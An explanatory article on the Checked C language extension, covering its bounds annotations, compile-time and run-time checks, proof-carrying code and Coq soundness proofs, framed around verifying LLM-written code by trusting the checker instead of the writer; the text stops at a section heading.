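# Using the Checked C type checker to verify AI-written code without trusting the writer

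## What does it mean to trust the checker and not the writer?

Checked C is an extension of the C programming language that lets programmers declare in the code how much memory each pointer may reach. Its compiler checks those declarations. Microsoft began the project in 2015 to make existing C code safer without rewriting it in another language. Since 2024 it has also been a test case for how people can use code from a language model they have no particular reason to trust. The proposal is that they trust the program that checks the code instead.

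### Memory errors in C

C programs access memory through pointers. A pointer is an address, which is a number that gives a position in memory, and ordinary C does not attach a length to it. The function below fills a buffer, which is a block of memory, with the letter x.

```c
void fill(char *buf, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        buf[i] = 'x';
}

int main(void) {
    char name[8];
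    fill(name, 8);
}
```

The array `name` has eight elements, numbered 0 to 7. The loop condition should be `i < n`. With `<=`, the loop runs nine times, and the ninth write overwrites the memory just after the array, which is a buffer overflow. An ordinary C compiler accepts the program, and the program may seem to work. But an attacker who can influence how far such writes go and what they contain can overwrite other data or make the program run code the attacker chooses. Reading past the end of an array is also dangerous, because it can expose passwords or keys.

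Spatial memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory a pointer is allowed to access. Temporal memory safety means that it never uses memory after freeing it. The code `free(p); p[0] = 'x';` violates temporal safety even if element 0 was within bounds before the call to `free`. Checked C addresses spatial safety, and its developers state that it does not address use after free.

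*Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs* (Mohammed, Lal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that memory errors make up 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products over a decade and 90% of those in Android.

### Annotations, checkers and what they have to get right

In Checked C the first line of the function could look like this:

```c
void fill(_Array_ptr<char> buf : count(n), int n)
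```

`_Array_ptr<char>` is a checked pointer, one of the language's new types whose uses the compiler checks. The bounds annotation `count(n)` declares that code may access `n` elements through `buf`. The compiler inserts a test before each access unless it can show that the test is unnecessary. Here the test fails on the ninth pass through the loop, and the program stops before the write.

If the annotation itself is wrong and reads `count(n + 1)`, the test inside the function would let the ninth write through. But the call `fill(name, 8)` would then have to supply nine elements, and the compiler can reject it because `name` has only eight. If the annotation instead reads `count(n - 1)`, the compiler accepts the call and the program stops one write too early. The program is still broken, but it has not accessed memory outside `name`.

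A type checker is the part of a compiler that reads code without running it and accepts or rejects it by fixed rules about what kind of value each expression has. An annotation is information that the writer adds for the checker to use. "Writer" here means the person, conversion tool or language model that produced the code and its annotations. The checker applies the same rules whichever of these wrote the code.

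A checker is sound if it never accepts a program with the fault it claims to exclude. Checked C does some of its checks at run time, so soundness there means that an accepted program must stop before it goes out of bounds. A sound checker can still reject any number of good programs, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Every practical sound checker rejects some harmless code, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever go out of bounds.

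The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the settings it runs with, and any statement it accepts without proof. Trusting the checker and not the writer means keeping the writer out of the trusted base.

### Hard to find, mechanical to check

This arrangement is attractive because the right annotation can be harder to find than to check. Mohammed and colleagues give an example from vsftpd, a file transfer server. One of its functions copies text from an input buffer to an output buffer and puts a carriage return before each line feed that lacks one. To work out how large the output buffer must be, someone has to read the loop and notice that the input might consist entirely of line feeds, in which case every character becomes two. The right annotation is therefore `count(in_len * 2)`, where `in_len` is the length of the input.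 3C, an earlier tool that infers annotations by following arrays through a program, cannot find it because it only infers bounds that are a single variable or a constant.

Checking the annotation doesn't require the insight needed to write it. It requires confirming that each caller supplies a buffer at least twice the input length and that each write falls inside that buffer.

Sometimes no correct annotation exists until the writer changes the code. The source code of the Lua programming language contains a function that takes an array and adds one to an element, but nothing in the function indicates the array's length. The usual remedy in Checked C is to add a length parameter and change every caller to pass the length, then change the callers of those callers. People gladly hand this tedious work to a language model.

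Mohammed and colleagues describe verification in general as three steps: rewrite the code so that a checker can handle it, annotate it, and check it. They use the model for the first two steps and leave the checking step unchanged to preserve soundness. An unreliable writer is tolerable in the first two steps because a bad guess can fail the check and someone can try again.

### Proof-carrying code

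The idea of basing a security mechanism on this difference goes back to Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system's kernel, the part with unrestricted access to the machine, could run small programs from untrusted users. Their answer was proof-carrying code, in which the kernel's owner publishes a safety policy and the program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel runs the program only after verifying the proof.

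One of their examples shows the mechanism in miniature. The kernel keeps a table in which each user has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, and may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the program starts, register `r0` holds the address of the tag, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. Leaving aside a technical clause about the range of register values, the policy lets the program assume

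rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)),

where rd(a) means that reading address a is safe and wr(a) that writing there is safe.

The kernel then works backwards through the program's instructions and collects a condition for every memory access. Take a program that loads the tag, jumps to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise writes the data word. Its condition is

rd(r0) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)),

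which follows from the assumption in a couple of steps. The supplier writes those steps out, and they are the proof. If someone deletes the jump, the condition becomes rd(r0) ∧ wr(r0 + 8). That does not follow, since the tag might be zero, and the old proof no longer fits the condition that the kernel has computed for itself. Tampering gets through only when the altered program still obeys the policy, and then it does no harm that the policy forbids.

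Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application is interested in. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language, one of the least safe languages. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no added tests. Finding the proofs was harder. Their software did it automatically for these filters, which contain no loops, but they considered the lack of a general method one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

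The following year, Necula wrote in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver of the code must trust its own safety policy to be sound and a simple proof-checking algorithm to be implemented correctly. A naive version of the type checker at the core of that algorithm took a couple of pages of code. Necula contrasted this with cryptographic signatures, which can establish that code came from a trusted person or compiler. Signatures rest on personal authority, and trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. A checked proof gives the receiver evidence about the code itself rather than about its writer.

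Necula also compared safety proofs to types, and proof validation to type checking. Necula's later textbook chapter, *Proof-Carrying Code*, went further and treated type declarations inside untrusted code as a form of the same technique. Java bytecode verifiers, for example, need only short declarations and leave much of the verification to the checker. Foundational proof-carrying code instead keeps the checker as small as possible, which makes it easier to trust but requires the supplier to send a detailed proof of everything.

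Checked C is near the Java end of that scale, because a bounds annotation is a very short explanation of why the code is safe, and the program that checks it is a full C compiler. Necula and Lee checked the finished machine code, so they did not have to trust the tools that produced it. Checked C checks source code, and the same compiler then translates that source and inserts the run-time tests, so the trusted base must also include the translation.

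### Checked C from 2015 to 2026

Checked C descends mainly from Cyclone and Deputy. Cyclone, a safe dialect of C from AT&T and Cornell University, appeared in 2002 and used labels on pointers to determine which safety checks each one needed. Deputy, from 2007, provided pointers with declared bounds. According to Mohammed and colleagues, Checked C differs from both by allowing checked and unchecked code in the same program.

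The Checked C developers chose to let programmers convert old code a piece at a time because they judged that rewriting systems software in a newer language such as Rust would be costly, slow and risky, especially if security was the only motive. *Checked C* (Tarditi, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) presented the design, built on the widely used Clang compiler. It introduced checked regions, which are stretches of code that allow only checked pointers and safe operations, and bounds-safe interfaces, which put bounds on ordinary C functions so that checked code can call them.

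Microsoft stopped developing Checked C and its compiler in 2021. Work continued in a fork, a separate copy of the code, which was in use from 2021 to 2024 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source repositories. The project became a non-profit in 2023, and in 2024 the developers merged the fork back into the original repositories.

Maintenance of Checked C had lagged by 2026. The newest compiler release, Checked C (2023), is version 12.0.2, dated 13 November 2023, and it was still at the top of the release list in November 2025. The version number follows Clang's, and LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* had reached 23.1.0 by August 2026, eleven major versions later. The last change that Ecosyste.ms recorded in the main compiler repository dates from 15 September 2024, but the record was made that same month, so it could not show later work. In September 2026 the Checked C organisation page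 still described an active research project, but it also listed a 2023 conference as upcoming.

The Checked C compiler is available, with a written specification, but there is little public sign that anyone is keeping it up to date. That is a real obstacle for a team that wants to adopt it now. It matters less for the question of whether a checker can replace trust in the writer. Checked C has an advantage there, because researchers have both proved theorems about it and used a language model with it.

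### The claim

Mohammed and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research in India, built a tool called MSA that uses a language model to help convert C programs to Checked C. The researchers acknowledge that language models make things up, but the Checked C compiler checks every annotation the tool generates. Hence, they write, "even if the LLM falters and generates a wrong annotation, safety is not compromised." On this account, the model's accuracy determines how much work remains for the developer but not whether the finished program is safe.

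That is a strong claim, and it depends on several conditions which the sentence leaves out:

- The checker has to be sound, both as a set of rules on paper and as a compiler that somebody programmed.
- The code must contain no statements that the checker takes on trust. Checked C has such a statement, the assumed cast, with which a writer asserts the bounds of a pointer and nothing tests the assertion. Mohammed and colleagues had to add some of these by hand to get vsftpd through the compiler.
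- The program must contain no unannotated code. Ordinary C can sit alongside checked code, and the guarantee for a mixed program is only that any out-of-bounds access stems from the unchecked part.
- The property has to be the right one. A program can stay within bounds everywhere and still free memory too early, or delete the wrong file.

Proof-carrying code needs a sound checker and a well-chosen policy as much as Checked C does, but it is stricter about the other two conditions. Its kernel runs only code that has a proof, and the only unproved rules a proof can use are those the kernel's owner has published. In Checked C, the writer who supplies the annotations can also put an assumed cast or a block of unchecked code in the same file.

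## How does the Checked C compiler check an annotation?

Checked C has two chances to catch a wrong annotation. During compilation, the compiler compares the memory a declaration requires with the memory the supplied pointer is allowed to access. It also inserts tests that compare each access with the declaration while the program runs. These tests rely on the declaration being correct, so they can stop an access that goes beyond it but cannot detect a declaration that claims more memory than exists. Only the compile-time comparison can detect such a declaration. If the compiler cannot settle the comparison, it prints a warning by default and still compiles the program.

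### Pointer types and bounds annotations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Model of Checked C (Extended Version)*, describe three types of checked pointer, in which `T` stands for the type of the data:

- `_Ptr<T>` points to a single object. The program can use it to reach the object but cannot do arithmetic on it.
- `_Array_ptr<T>` points to an array and allows arithmetic. Its bounds annotation gives the extent of the array.
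- `_Nt_array_ptr<T>` points to an array that ends with a null terminator, the zero with which C marks the end of a string. Its annotation gives only a minimum length, since the string may continue further.

Any of them may also be null, the value that C programs use to mean "no object". A header file supplies optional shorter names, such as `array_ptr` for `_Array_ptr`.

Bounds annotations also come in three forms. `count(n)` allows access to `n` elements. `byte_count(n)` allows access to `n` bytes, which suits functions such as `memcpy` that copy memory regardless of what it contains. `bounds(low, high)` allows access to memory from address `low` up to but not including `high`. The compiler converts the other two forms to this one, so for a pointer `p`, `count(n)` means `bounds(p, p + n)`. In C, `p + n` is the address `n` elements past `p`, whatever their size in bytes.

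The `bounds` form is useful for pointers that move. This function sets every element of an array to zero:

```c
void clear(_Array_ptr<int> p : count(n), int n) {
    _Array_ptr<int> q : bounds(p, p + n) = p;
    while (q < p + n) {
        *q = 0;
        q++;
    }
}
```

If the loop advanced `p`, the range `count(n)` would move with it and, after one step, end one element beyond the array. The pointer `q` can move without shifting its range because that range depends on `p` and `n`, which stay the same.

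A Checked C pointer is just an address, as in ordinary C, so checked code can exchange pointers with existing libraries. Cyclone's "fat" pointers also stored their bounds in memory, but Checked C takes the bounds from the program's own variables, here `p` and `n`. If `n` changes, so does the range that the annotation allows.

Checked C therefore does not allow assignments or function calls in an annotation. It also does not allow variables whose address the program takes, because other code could then change them through a pointer in a way the compiler cannot follow. Inside a structure, C's way of grouping related variables, an annotation may refer only to members of the same structure. The 2018 version also required programs to initialise every checked pointer where they declared it, so that it never held a leftover address.

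Some correct programs do not fit these rules. The 2018 Checked C paper reports that three of its benchmark programs needed extra structures because an annotation could not describe array pointers stored inside another array. A programmer may also know, for reasons particular to the program, that an array is always long enough, but Mohammed and colleagues point out that there is no way to explain such an invariant to the compiler. The programmer has to add a length parameter or ask for a run-time test.

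### Comparing bounds at compile time

The compiler makes a comparison whenever the program initialises a checked array pointer, assigns to it or passes it to a function. The 2018 Checked C paper describes the parts of this process, which amount to three steps:

1. The compiler determines the required bounds from the declaration of the variable or parameter that will receive the pointer. For a function call, it replaces the parameters with the actual arguments. If a function declares `a : count(n + 5)` and the call passes `b` and `m`, the required bounds are `bounds(b, b + m + 5)`.
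2. It infers the bounds of the pointer that the program supplies. A variable has the bounds in its declaration. `p + 1` has the same bounds as `p`, since moving a pointer does not change which memory it may reach. `&x[3]`, the address of one element, keeps the bounds of the whole array `x`, but the address of a structure member has the bounds of that member only.
3. It checks that the required range lies inside the inferred range.

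Written out, with the required range running from L₁ to H₁ and the inferred range from L₂ to H₂, the third step has to establish that

L₂ ≤ L₁ and H₁ ≤ H₂.

An assignment can therefore narrow a pointer's bounds but not widen them. A program can pass a ten-element array to a function that needs eight elements, but not to one that needs twelve.

Each comparison relies on an earlier declaration, which the compiler compared with a still earlier one. The chain ends where the program creates the memory, such as the definition of a ten-element array or a call to `malloc`, C's function for requesting memory. That is the only place where the compiler compares the declared size directly with the real size. If any step in the chain is wrong, every later comparison can succeed and the program can still go out of bounds.

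The comparison is difficult because the ends of the ranges are usually expressions whose values aren't known until the program runs. The developers wanted the checking to be fast and predictable, and the 2018 compiler could only recognise bounds that were the same expression after simplifying constants, and compare ranges whose ends were at fixed offsets from a common starting point.

Plenty of correct code falls outside those cases. The Checked C user manual, a wiki page last edited in April 2018, has an example in which `p` has bounds `count(len)` and the program skips the first element:

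```c
_Array_ptr<int> r : count(len - 1) = p + 1;
```

The required range runs from `p + 1` to `p + 1 + len - 1`, which equals `p + len`. The inferred range, from `p` to `p + len`, contains this range, so the declaration is valid. But the compiler could not cancel the `+ 1` and `- 1`, and reported that it was unable to prove the declaration valid. Duan, Yang and colleagues, in *Refactoring the FreeBSD Kernel with Checked C*, met an even simpler case when they converted parts of the FreeBSD operating system. Their compiler, from November 2019, could not infer that `p + x - x` has the same bounds as `p`.

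A program can also invalidate a declaration without changing the pointer. If `p` has bounds `count(len)` and the next statement adds one to `len`, the declared range grows while the array stays the same size. So the compiler also has to check assignments to any variable that an annotation mentions. In 2018 the developers had designed this check but not implemented it, and they confirmed by hand that their benchmarks contained no such assignments. The Checked C project page lists a 2020 talk on a framework for checking the soundness of bounds and a new algorithm for comparing expressions.

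### Errors and warnings

According to the Checked C manual, a comparison has three possible results:

| Result | Default message | Can an option silence it? | Does the program compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration is valid | None | Not applicable | Yes |
| The declaration is invalid | Error | No | No |
| The compiler cannot decide | Warning | Yes | Yes |

The warning has the same severity inside and outside checked regions. The manual gives separate options for silencing it in each, but advises against using the one for checked regions. It strongly recommends reviewing the declarations by hand before silencing the warnings.

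This manual describes an early compiler, but later versions behaved the same way. Duan and colleagues got a warning for `p + x - x`. In *Compiler does not enforce initialization of stack-allocated _Nt_checked array with null terminator*, the GitHub user mattmccutchen-cci compiled a file that consisted entirely of a checked region. The user ran the compiler on a 2020 version of Ubuntu, with only the option for debugging information. It printed "cannot prove argument meets declared bounds" as a warning and produced a program. The expected and inferred bounds listed in the message were identical, and the user attributed the warning to an unrelated compiler bug.

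When the compiler cannot decide a comparison, it only gives a warning, because treating every such case as an error would have made it reject large amounts of harmless code. The compiler could originally prove very little, so *Warning for when bounds declarations are not provably true* (dtarditi, 2017) added the warning but left it off by default. A later change to the Checked C code turned on the checking of declarations everywhere and let the compiler use some simple facts about equality.

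The compiler rejects a declaration that it can show to be wrong. It also rejects a pointer with no known bounds where bounds are required. For example, in *Bounds safe interfaces*, a page of the Checked C project's wiki, a function receives an ordinary `char *buf` and assigns it to a checked pointer with bounds `count(n)`. The compiler reports an error because the program doesn't specify how long `buf` is. By default, the compiler does not reject a declaration that is wrong in a way it cannot prove.

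The Checked C compiler does not insert a run-time check for a declaration it cannot prove, so the programmer has to request one. Short descriptions of Checked C tend not to distinguish declarations from memory accesses. For example, according to *Fat Pointers for Temporal Memory Safety of C* (2022), the compiler rejects a program when it detects a violation and inserts run-time checks when it cannot prove safety. This is roughly true of memory accesses, but not of declarations.

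The compiler also prints a warning, not an error, when it finds a memory access that is certain to be out of bounds. This is much less serious than an undecided declaration, which has no run-time test, because the access still has one that stops the program if it gets there.

A team can close the gap with Clang's standard `-Werror` option, which turns warnings into errors. The FreeBSD kernel build already treated the bounds warning as an error, so Duan and colleagues had to deal with every piece of safe code that the compiler couldn't prove safe. One example copied four bytes out of a five-byte buffer, with the two lengths in separate variables, and failed to compile. They concluded that the compiler required the two lengths to be equal. Another explanation is that the compiler couldn't decide how the lengths compared. The design allows a program to narrow bounds, but according to the 2018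 manual, the compiler did not carry simple facts from one statement to the next. It may therefore have been unable to use the values 4 and 5.

The claim by Mohammed and colleagues that a model's wrong annotation cannot compromise safety depends on this setting. If the person or tool running the compiler checks only whether compilation succeeded, a wrong annotation can be accepted.

### Tests in the running program

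Before the program uses a `_Ptr`, it tests that the pointer is not null. Before it accesses `p[i]` through an `_Array_ptr` with bounds `bounds(low, high)`, it tests that `p` is not null and that

low ≤ p + i < high.

In the `fill` function from the previous section, this test fails at `i = 8` because `buf + 8` is not less than `buf + n` when `n` is 8.

A Checked C program tests a pointer's bounds when it accesses memory through the pointer, not when it changes the pointer. *Formalizing and Evaluating Checked C* gives the example of a pointer `q` whose bounds are `bounds(p, p + c)`. The program can execute `q++` without a test, but before it executes `*q = 1`, it tests that `p ≤ q < p + c`. Deputy instead tested pointers before arithmetic, because it required every pointer to always stay within its bounds.

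When a test fails, the program executes an illegal instruction, which makes the processor hand control to the operating system. The operating system then sends the program a signal that normally terminates it. The Checked C manual shows how to catch the signal and exit the program in a more orderly way.

Testing every access would be wasteful, so the compiler passes the code with its tests to LLVM, the set of compiler components on which Clang is built. LLVM removes a test if it can prove that the test always succeeds. Suppose a function copies from an array `from` with bounds `count(n)` to an array `to` with bounds `count(m)`:

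```c
_Dynamic_check(n <= m);
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    to[i] = from[i];
```

The loop condition guarantees that `i` is less than `n`, so the test on `from[i]` is unnecessary. The programmer wrote the test on the first line by hand. It runs once, before the loop, and stops the program if `n` is greater than `m`. Inside the loop, LLVM can then conclude that `i` is also less than `m`, so it also removes the test on `to[i]`, which would otherwise run for every element.

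A mistaken `_Dynamic_check` cannot make memory unsafe. At worst, it stops a program that would have run without a problem. However, a bug in LLVM's optimiser could remove a runtime check that the program needed, so the optimiser is part of the trusted base, along with the type checker.

### Strings

Programs often don't store a string's length in a variable. Instead, they read until they reach the terminator, which a fixed bound would not allow. Checked C handles this with bounds widening.

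If an `_Nt_array_ptr` has bounds `count(n)`, the program may read the element at position `n`, just past the declared range. If that element is not zero, the string has not ended yet, and there must be at least one more element after it. The compiler therefore extends the bounds by one, but only in the part of the code that runs when the element is not zero:

```c
int has_two_chars(_Nt_array_ptr<char> s) {
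    if (s[0] != '\0') {
        if (s[1] != '\0')
            return 1;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

Without an annotation, `s` has bounds `count(0)`, so the program can read `s[0]`. Inside the first `if`, the bounds are `count(1)`, so the program can also read `s[1]`. If a writer deleted the first condition, the read of `s[1]` would be out of bounds even for a long string, because the code would not have checked that the string was long enough. Calling `strlen`, the C function that measures a string, also widens the bounds to the length it returns.

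Li and colleagues give a realistic example of a function in a JSON parser that reads four hexadecimal digits from a string inside four nested conditions. Each condition widens the bounds by one. The compiler can prove that all four reads are safe, and the finished program contains no bounds tests for them.

Widening is safe only if the terminator is there. A string pointer with bounds `count(n)` therefore needs `n + 1` elements of memory, and the program may write only zero to the element just past the bounds. A program can convert a string pointer to an ordinary array pointer of the same length, which can't be used to overwrite the terminator because its bounds exclude it. The reverse conversion is an error. The project's wiki gives the example of `strcmp`, which compares two strings by reading until they differ or end. The compiler rejects a call that passes it an `_Array_ptr`, because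 `strcmp` could read past the end of an array that has no terminator.

### Dynamic casts

When the compiler can't decide whether a declaration is valid, the programmer can move the question to run time with a dynamic cast. For the example in which `r` skips the first element of `p`, the Checked C manual recommends writing the right-hand side as

```c
dynamic_bounds_cast<array_ptr<int>>(p + 1, count(len - 1))
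```

The compiler then accepts the new bounds without proof and inserts a test that they lie within the old ones. Here the test succeeds and the program continues with a pointer to `len - 1` elements. If the bounds had been too wide, the program would have stopped at the cast, before using the pointer.

Li and colleagues needed a dynamic cast in a loop that runs only while `q < p + n`. The loop passes `q` to a function that expects a pointer to a single object, so at least one element must remain. The loop condition guarantees this, but the compiler could not infer it. Duan and colleagues used casts to shrink bounds, for instance where the kernel fills a buffer piece by piece and the remaining space shrinks. They also wrote versions of the kernel's memory-copying functions that contained the cast, so other programmers would not have to add it at every call.

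A dynamic cast is a convenient way to handle doubtful annotations in code from an untrusted writer. A model that wraps every difficult pointer in a dynamic cast will produce a slower program that might stop unexpectedly, but it cannot use the cast to access memory beyond the original pointer's declared bounds. An assumed cast does not provide this protection because nothing checks it.

### A worked example: fifteen elements from an array of ten

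Checked C's *Inference on Bounds Declaration*, a report in the project's issue tracker, contains a program in which the same mistake produces an error or a warning depending on how the call is written. This is a shortened version with some names changed:

```c
int sum(_Array_ptr<int> a : count(n + 5), int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n + 5; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
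}

int relay(_Array_ptr<int> b : count(m), int m) {
    return sum(b, m);
}
```

The main program has an array `data` containing the ten numbers from 0 to 9. The function `sum` requires `n + 5` elements, so a call with `n = 10` needs fifteen.

If the main program calls `sum(data, 10)` directly, the compiler can work with constants. The first parameter's declared bounds require 10 + 5 elements, but the array has only 10, so the compiler stops with the error "argument does not meet declared bounds for 1st parameter".

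If the main program calls `relay(data, 10)`, that call is fine, because `relay` asks for ten elements and gets ten. The problem is now the call inside `relay`, where the required bounds are `bounds(b, b + m + 5)` and the inferred bounds are `bounds(b, b + m)`. Since `m + 5` is more than `m`, this call asks for too much whatever the value of `m`, but the compiler could not prove it. The person who reported the problem suspected that the compiler lacked the fact that `m + 5 > m`, or that it had trouble with the grouping of the additions. The compiler printed the warning "cannot prove argument meets declared bounds for 1st parameter" and compiled the program.

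What happens next follows from the rule for run-time tests. The loop in `sum` runs from `i = 0` to `i = 14`, and each time the program tests whether

a ≤ a + i < a + 15.

All fifteen tests succeed, and LLVM may remove them because the loop condition already guarantees the result. The last five reads are beyond the end of `data`, so `sum` returns the correct total of 45 plus whatever five numbers are in the neighbouring memory. With four-byte integers, the program reads 20 bytes outside the array. If the loop wrote to the array, it would overwrite those bytes. Both functions use only checked pointers, and putting them in checked regions would not by default turn the warning into an error.

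There are several ways to change the code. The messages in the first two rows of the table come from the report, and the remaining entries follow from the rules above.

| Version of the code | Message | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| `count(n + 5)`, direct call | Error | There is no program to run |
| `count(n + 5)`, call through `relay` | Warning | Reads five elements past the end |
| The same, with a dynamic cast to `count(m + 5)` in `relay` | None | Stops at the cast |
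| `count(n)`, loop still runs to `n + 5` | None | Stops before the eleventh read |
| `count(n)`, loop runs to `n` | None | Returns 45 |

The last version fixes the bug, assuming that `sum` was meant to add up `n` elements. In the version before it, the loop is wrong but the annotation is right, so the run-time test catches the out-of-bounds access. A wrong annotation is more dangerous than a wrong loop, because the test checks each access against the bounds given in the annotation.

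If `sum` really does need five extra elements, its annotation is correct and the one on `relay` is too weak. Changing `relay` to `count(m + 5)` makes the required and inferred bounds identical, so the warning goes away. The compiler then checks the new requirement at the call `relay(data, 10)`, where the array's size is known, and reports an error because the call requires 15 elements and the array has only 10.

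### The cost of the tests

The 2018 Checked C paper measured the slowdown on thirteen small programs from Olden and Ptrdist, two benchmark suites of programs that rely heavily on pointers. It used the median of 21 runs of each program with and without the changes. The average slowdown was 8.6%, and more than half of the programs slowed down by less than 1%.

The slowdown differed greatly between the suites. None of the nine Olden programs slowed down by more than 8.3%. The four from Ptrdist slowed down by 12.8%, 23.5%, 25.9% and 49.3%. The largest slowdown was in yacr2, which plans the routes of wires on a computer chip. Deputy had slowed the same program by 98%. Compiling took 24.3% longer on average with Checked C, and the compiled code was 7.4% larger.

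The researchers had not completely converted the programs behind these figures. On average, 9.3% of the lines remained unchecked, almost entirely because checked regions do not allow `printf` and similar functions that accept a variable number of arguments. The researchers reviewed the compiler's warnings by hand. If a declaration was obviously valid, they moved the code into an unchecked block. Otherwise, they added a dynamic cast. A process that always added a cast instead of relying on human judgement would add more tests, though the paper does not measure how much slower the programs would be.

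Duan and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in FreeBSD after converting code for system calls (the requests programs make to the kernel) and parts of the code for UDP and IP, two basic internet protocols. The converted kernel was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the original, by around 1% or less. The compiler had inserted at least 173 run-time tests, which the researchers counted by looking for the illegal instruction that follows a failed test.

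The FreeBSD paper gives two explanations for its result. In many of the system calls, the kernel copies data to or from a local variable of known size, so the compiler can easily prove the length is right and remove the test. The converted network code handles only packet headers, so it runs once per packet however much data the packet contains. The FreeBSD result is therefore a good guide to the cost of checking similar code, but the Ptrdist programs are a better guide when the tests remain inside a busy loop.

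## What has been proved about checked code?

The compiler's rules for comparing bounds and testing accesses look sensible, but they could still accept an unsafe program that nobody thought of. Only a proof that covers every program the rules accept can exclude that. Checked C includes nearly all of C, so it is too large for a convenient proof. Researchers have instead defined small languages with its main features and proved theorems about those.

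*Achieving Safety Incrementally with Checked C* (Ruef, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2019) defined the first of these languages, CoreChkC. Li and colleagues extended it in a formal model published in 2022. Both teams wrote their proofs in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Readers therefore don't have to trust the researchers' reasoning, but Coq can't check whether the small language describes Checked C accurately.

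### Stuck programs and stopped programs

A CoreChkC program is an expression, and running it means rewriting the expression one step at a time until only a number is left. Pointers are numbers too, because they are addresses. The heap `H` is a table of the values stored at each address. One step looks like this:

(H, e) →ᵐ (H′, r)

A step turns the expression `e` into the result `r` and may change the heap from `H` to `H′`. The step's mode, `m`, is `c` in checked code and `u` in unchecked code. The result is usually another expression, but it can also be `Null` if a null test on a checked pointer fails, or `Bounds` if a bounds test on one fails.

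A program is stuck if it has not finished and no rule determines what happens next. For example, a program is stuck if it tries to read address 5000 when the heap has nothing there. In ordinary C, an out-of-bounds access is undefined behaviour, so the language puts no limit on what the program does afterwards. A failed run-time test does not make the program stuck, because the model has a rule that stops the program with the result `Bounds`.

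This CoreChkC program allocates an array of three integers and tries to read a fourth:

```
let p = malloc@(array 3 int) in
*(p + 3)
```

Suppose the array occupies addresses 100 to 102. In the model every pointer carries its type, so `p` is the number 100 with the type "checked pointer to an array of 3 integers". Adding 3 gives the address 103 and reduces the length in the type to 0, so reading through the resulting pointer gives `Bounds`. If the program converted `p` to an ordinary pointer and used that to read address 103 in an unchecked block, there would be no test. If the heap has nothing at 103, the program is stuck.

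If another array started at 103, the unchecked read would succeed and return a number from that array. The read isn't stuck in the model, although most programmers would call it a buffer overflow. Checked code avoids the problem because the length comes from the allocation and pointer arithmetic can only reduce it. A checked read of the fourth element gives `Bounds` no matter what is at address 103.

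### How a type rule keeps unchecked pointers out

The type checker decides which expressions are acceptable in which mode. Write m ⊢ e : τ for "in mode m, expression e has type τ", and ptrᶜ and ptrᵘ for checked and unchecked pointers. Slightly simplified, the rule for reading through a pointer is:

If m ⊢ e : ptrᵏ τ, and k = u ⇒ m = u, then m ⊢ *e : τ.

The condition in the middle means that only unchecked code may read through an unchecked pointer. Here is a program that breaks the rule:

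```
let p = malloc@int in
let q = (ptrᵘ int) p in
*q
```

The first line creates a checked pointer, and the second converts it to an unchecked one. CoreChkC allows the conversion, since an address does no harm until the program uses it. (Real Checked C is stricter about ordinary pointers in checked regions.) On the last line `q` is an unchecked pointer, so k is u and the rule requires m to be u too. But CoreChkC treats code as checked unless the writer marks it otherwise, so m is c and the checker rejects the program. If the writer changes the last line to `unchecked *q`, the checker accepts it, and a reviewer can find the code that needs review by searching for `unchecked`.

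A writer might try the opposite conversion and turn an arbitrary number into a checked pointer, as in `*((ptrᶜ int) 5000)`. The cast rule prevents this by forbidding checked code from casting anything to a checked pointer type. Without it, the rule for reading would be useless, because a writer could relabel any pointer as checked. An assumed cast in Checked C relabels pointers in much the same way, so it counts as an unchecked operation in the model.

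### From progress and preservation to blame

Ruef and colleagues proved two theorems of a standard kind and combined them into a third.

**Progress.** If m ⊢ e : τ, then `e` is a finished number, can take a step (possibly to `Null` or `Bounds`), or is stuck in unchecked code.

Preservation means that a well-typed expression keeps its type when it takes a checked step: if c ⊢ e : τ and (H, e) →ᶜ (H′, e′), then c ⊢ e′ : τ. Every value that had a valid type in the heap `H` also keeps it in `H′`.

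**Blame.** Suppose c ⊢ e : τ and the program runs e → e₁ → … → eₖ. If eₖ is stuck, unchecked code is the cause.

The proof of the blame theorem considers two cases. If eₖ is still well-typed, then by progress it can be stuck only if the next operation is in unchecked code. If eₖ is not well-typed, some step must have broken the typing, because the program started out well-typed. By preservation, a checked step cannot do that, so that step was unchecked.

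It follows that a program with no unchecked code never gets stuck. For a mixed program the theorem is weaker, and in the second case the proof doesn't identify the step that caused the failure. The failure can also happen inside checked code. *CheckedCBox* (Li, Bhattar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unchecked caller that passes a two-element buffer to a checked function whose annotation requires five elements. Ruef and colleagues concluded that a reviewer can concentrate on the unchecked regions and trust the checked ones.

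Preservation was the hardest part to prove, because data structures can be circular. For a checked pointer to be valid, the memory behind it has to hold what its type declares. If a list node contains a pointer to itself, validating the pointer requires validating the node, which requires validating the pointer again. The researchers solved this by treating the pointer as valid while examining what it leads to. They then had to show that this assumption could be added and removed without changing which values count as valid. The whole Coq proof is about 3,500 lines, including comments.

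The idea of blame comes from research on languages that let programmers gradually add types to untyped code. Some of these languages test values whenever they pass from untyped to typed code, which is slow. Checked C adds no tests at that boundary. According to Ruef and colleagues, languages of this kind previously had no theorem connecting failures in typed code to errors in untyped code. They contrast their approach with RustBelt, where people prove by hand that a particular piece of unsafe Rust code behaves as its type requires. RustBelt can show that a program that mixes safe and unsafe code is safe, but each unsafe piece needs its own proof. The blame theorem needs no proof about any unchecked code, but it only establishes where the fault for a failure in checked code must lie.

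### Why the writer does not matter

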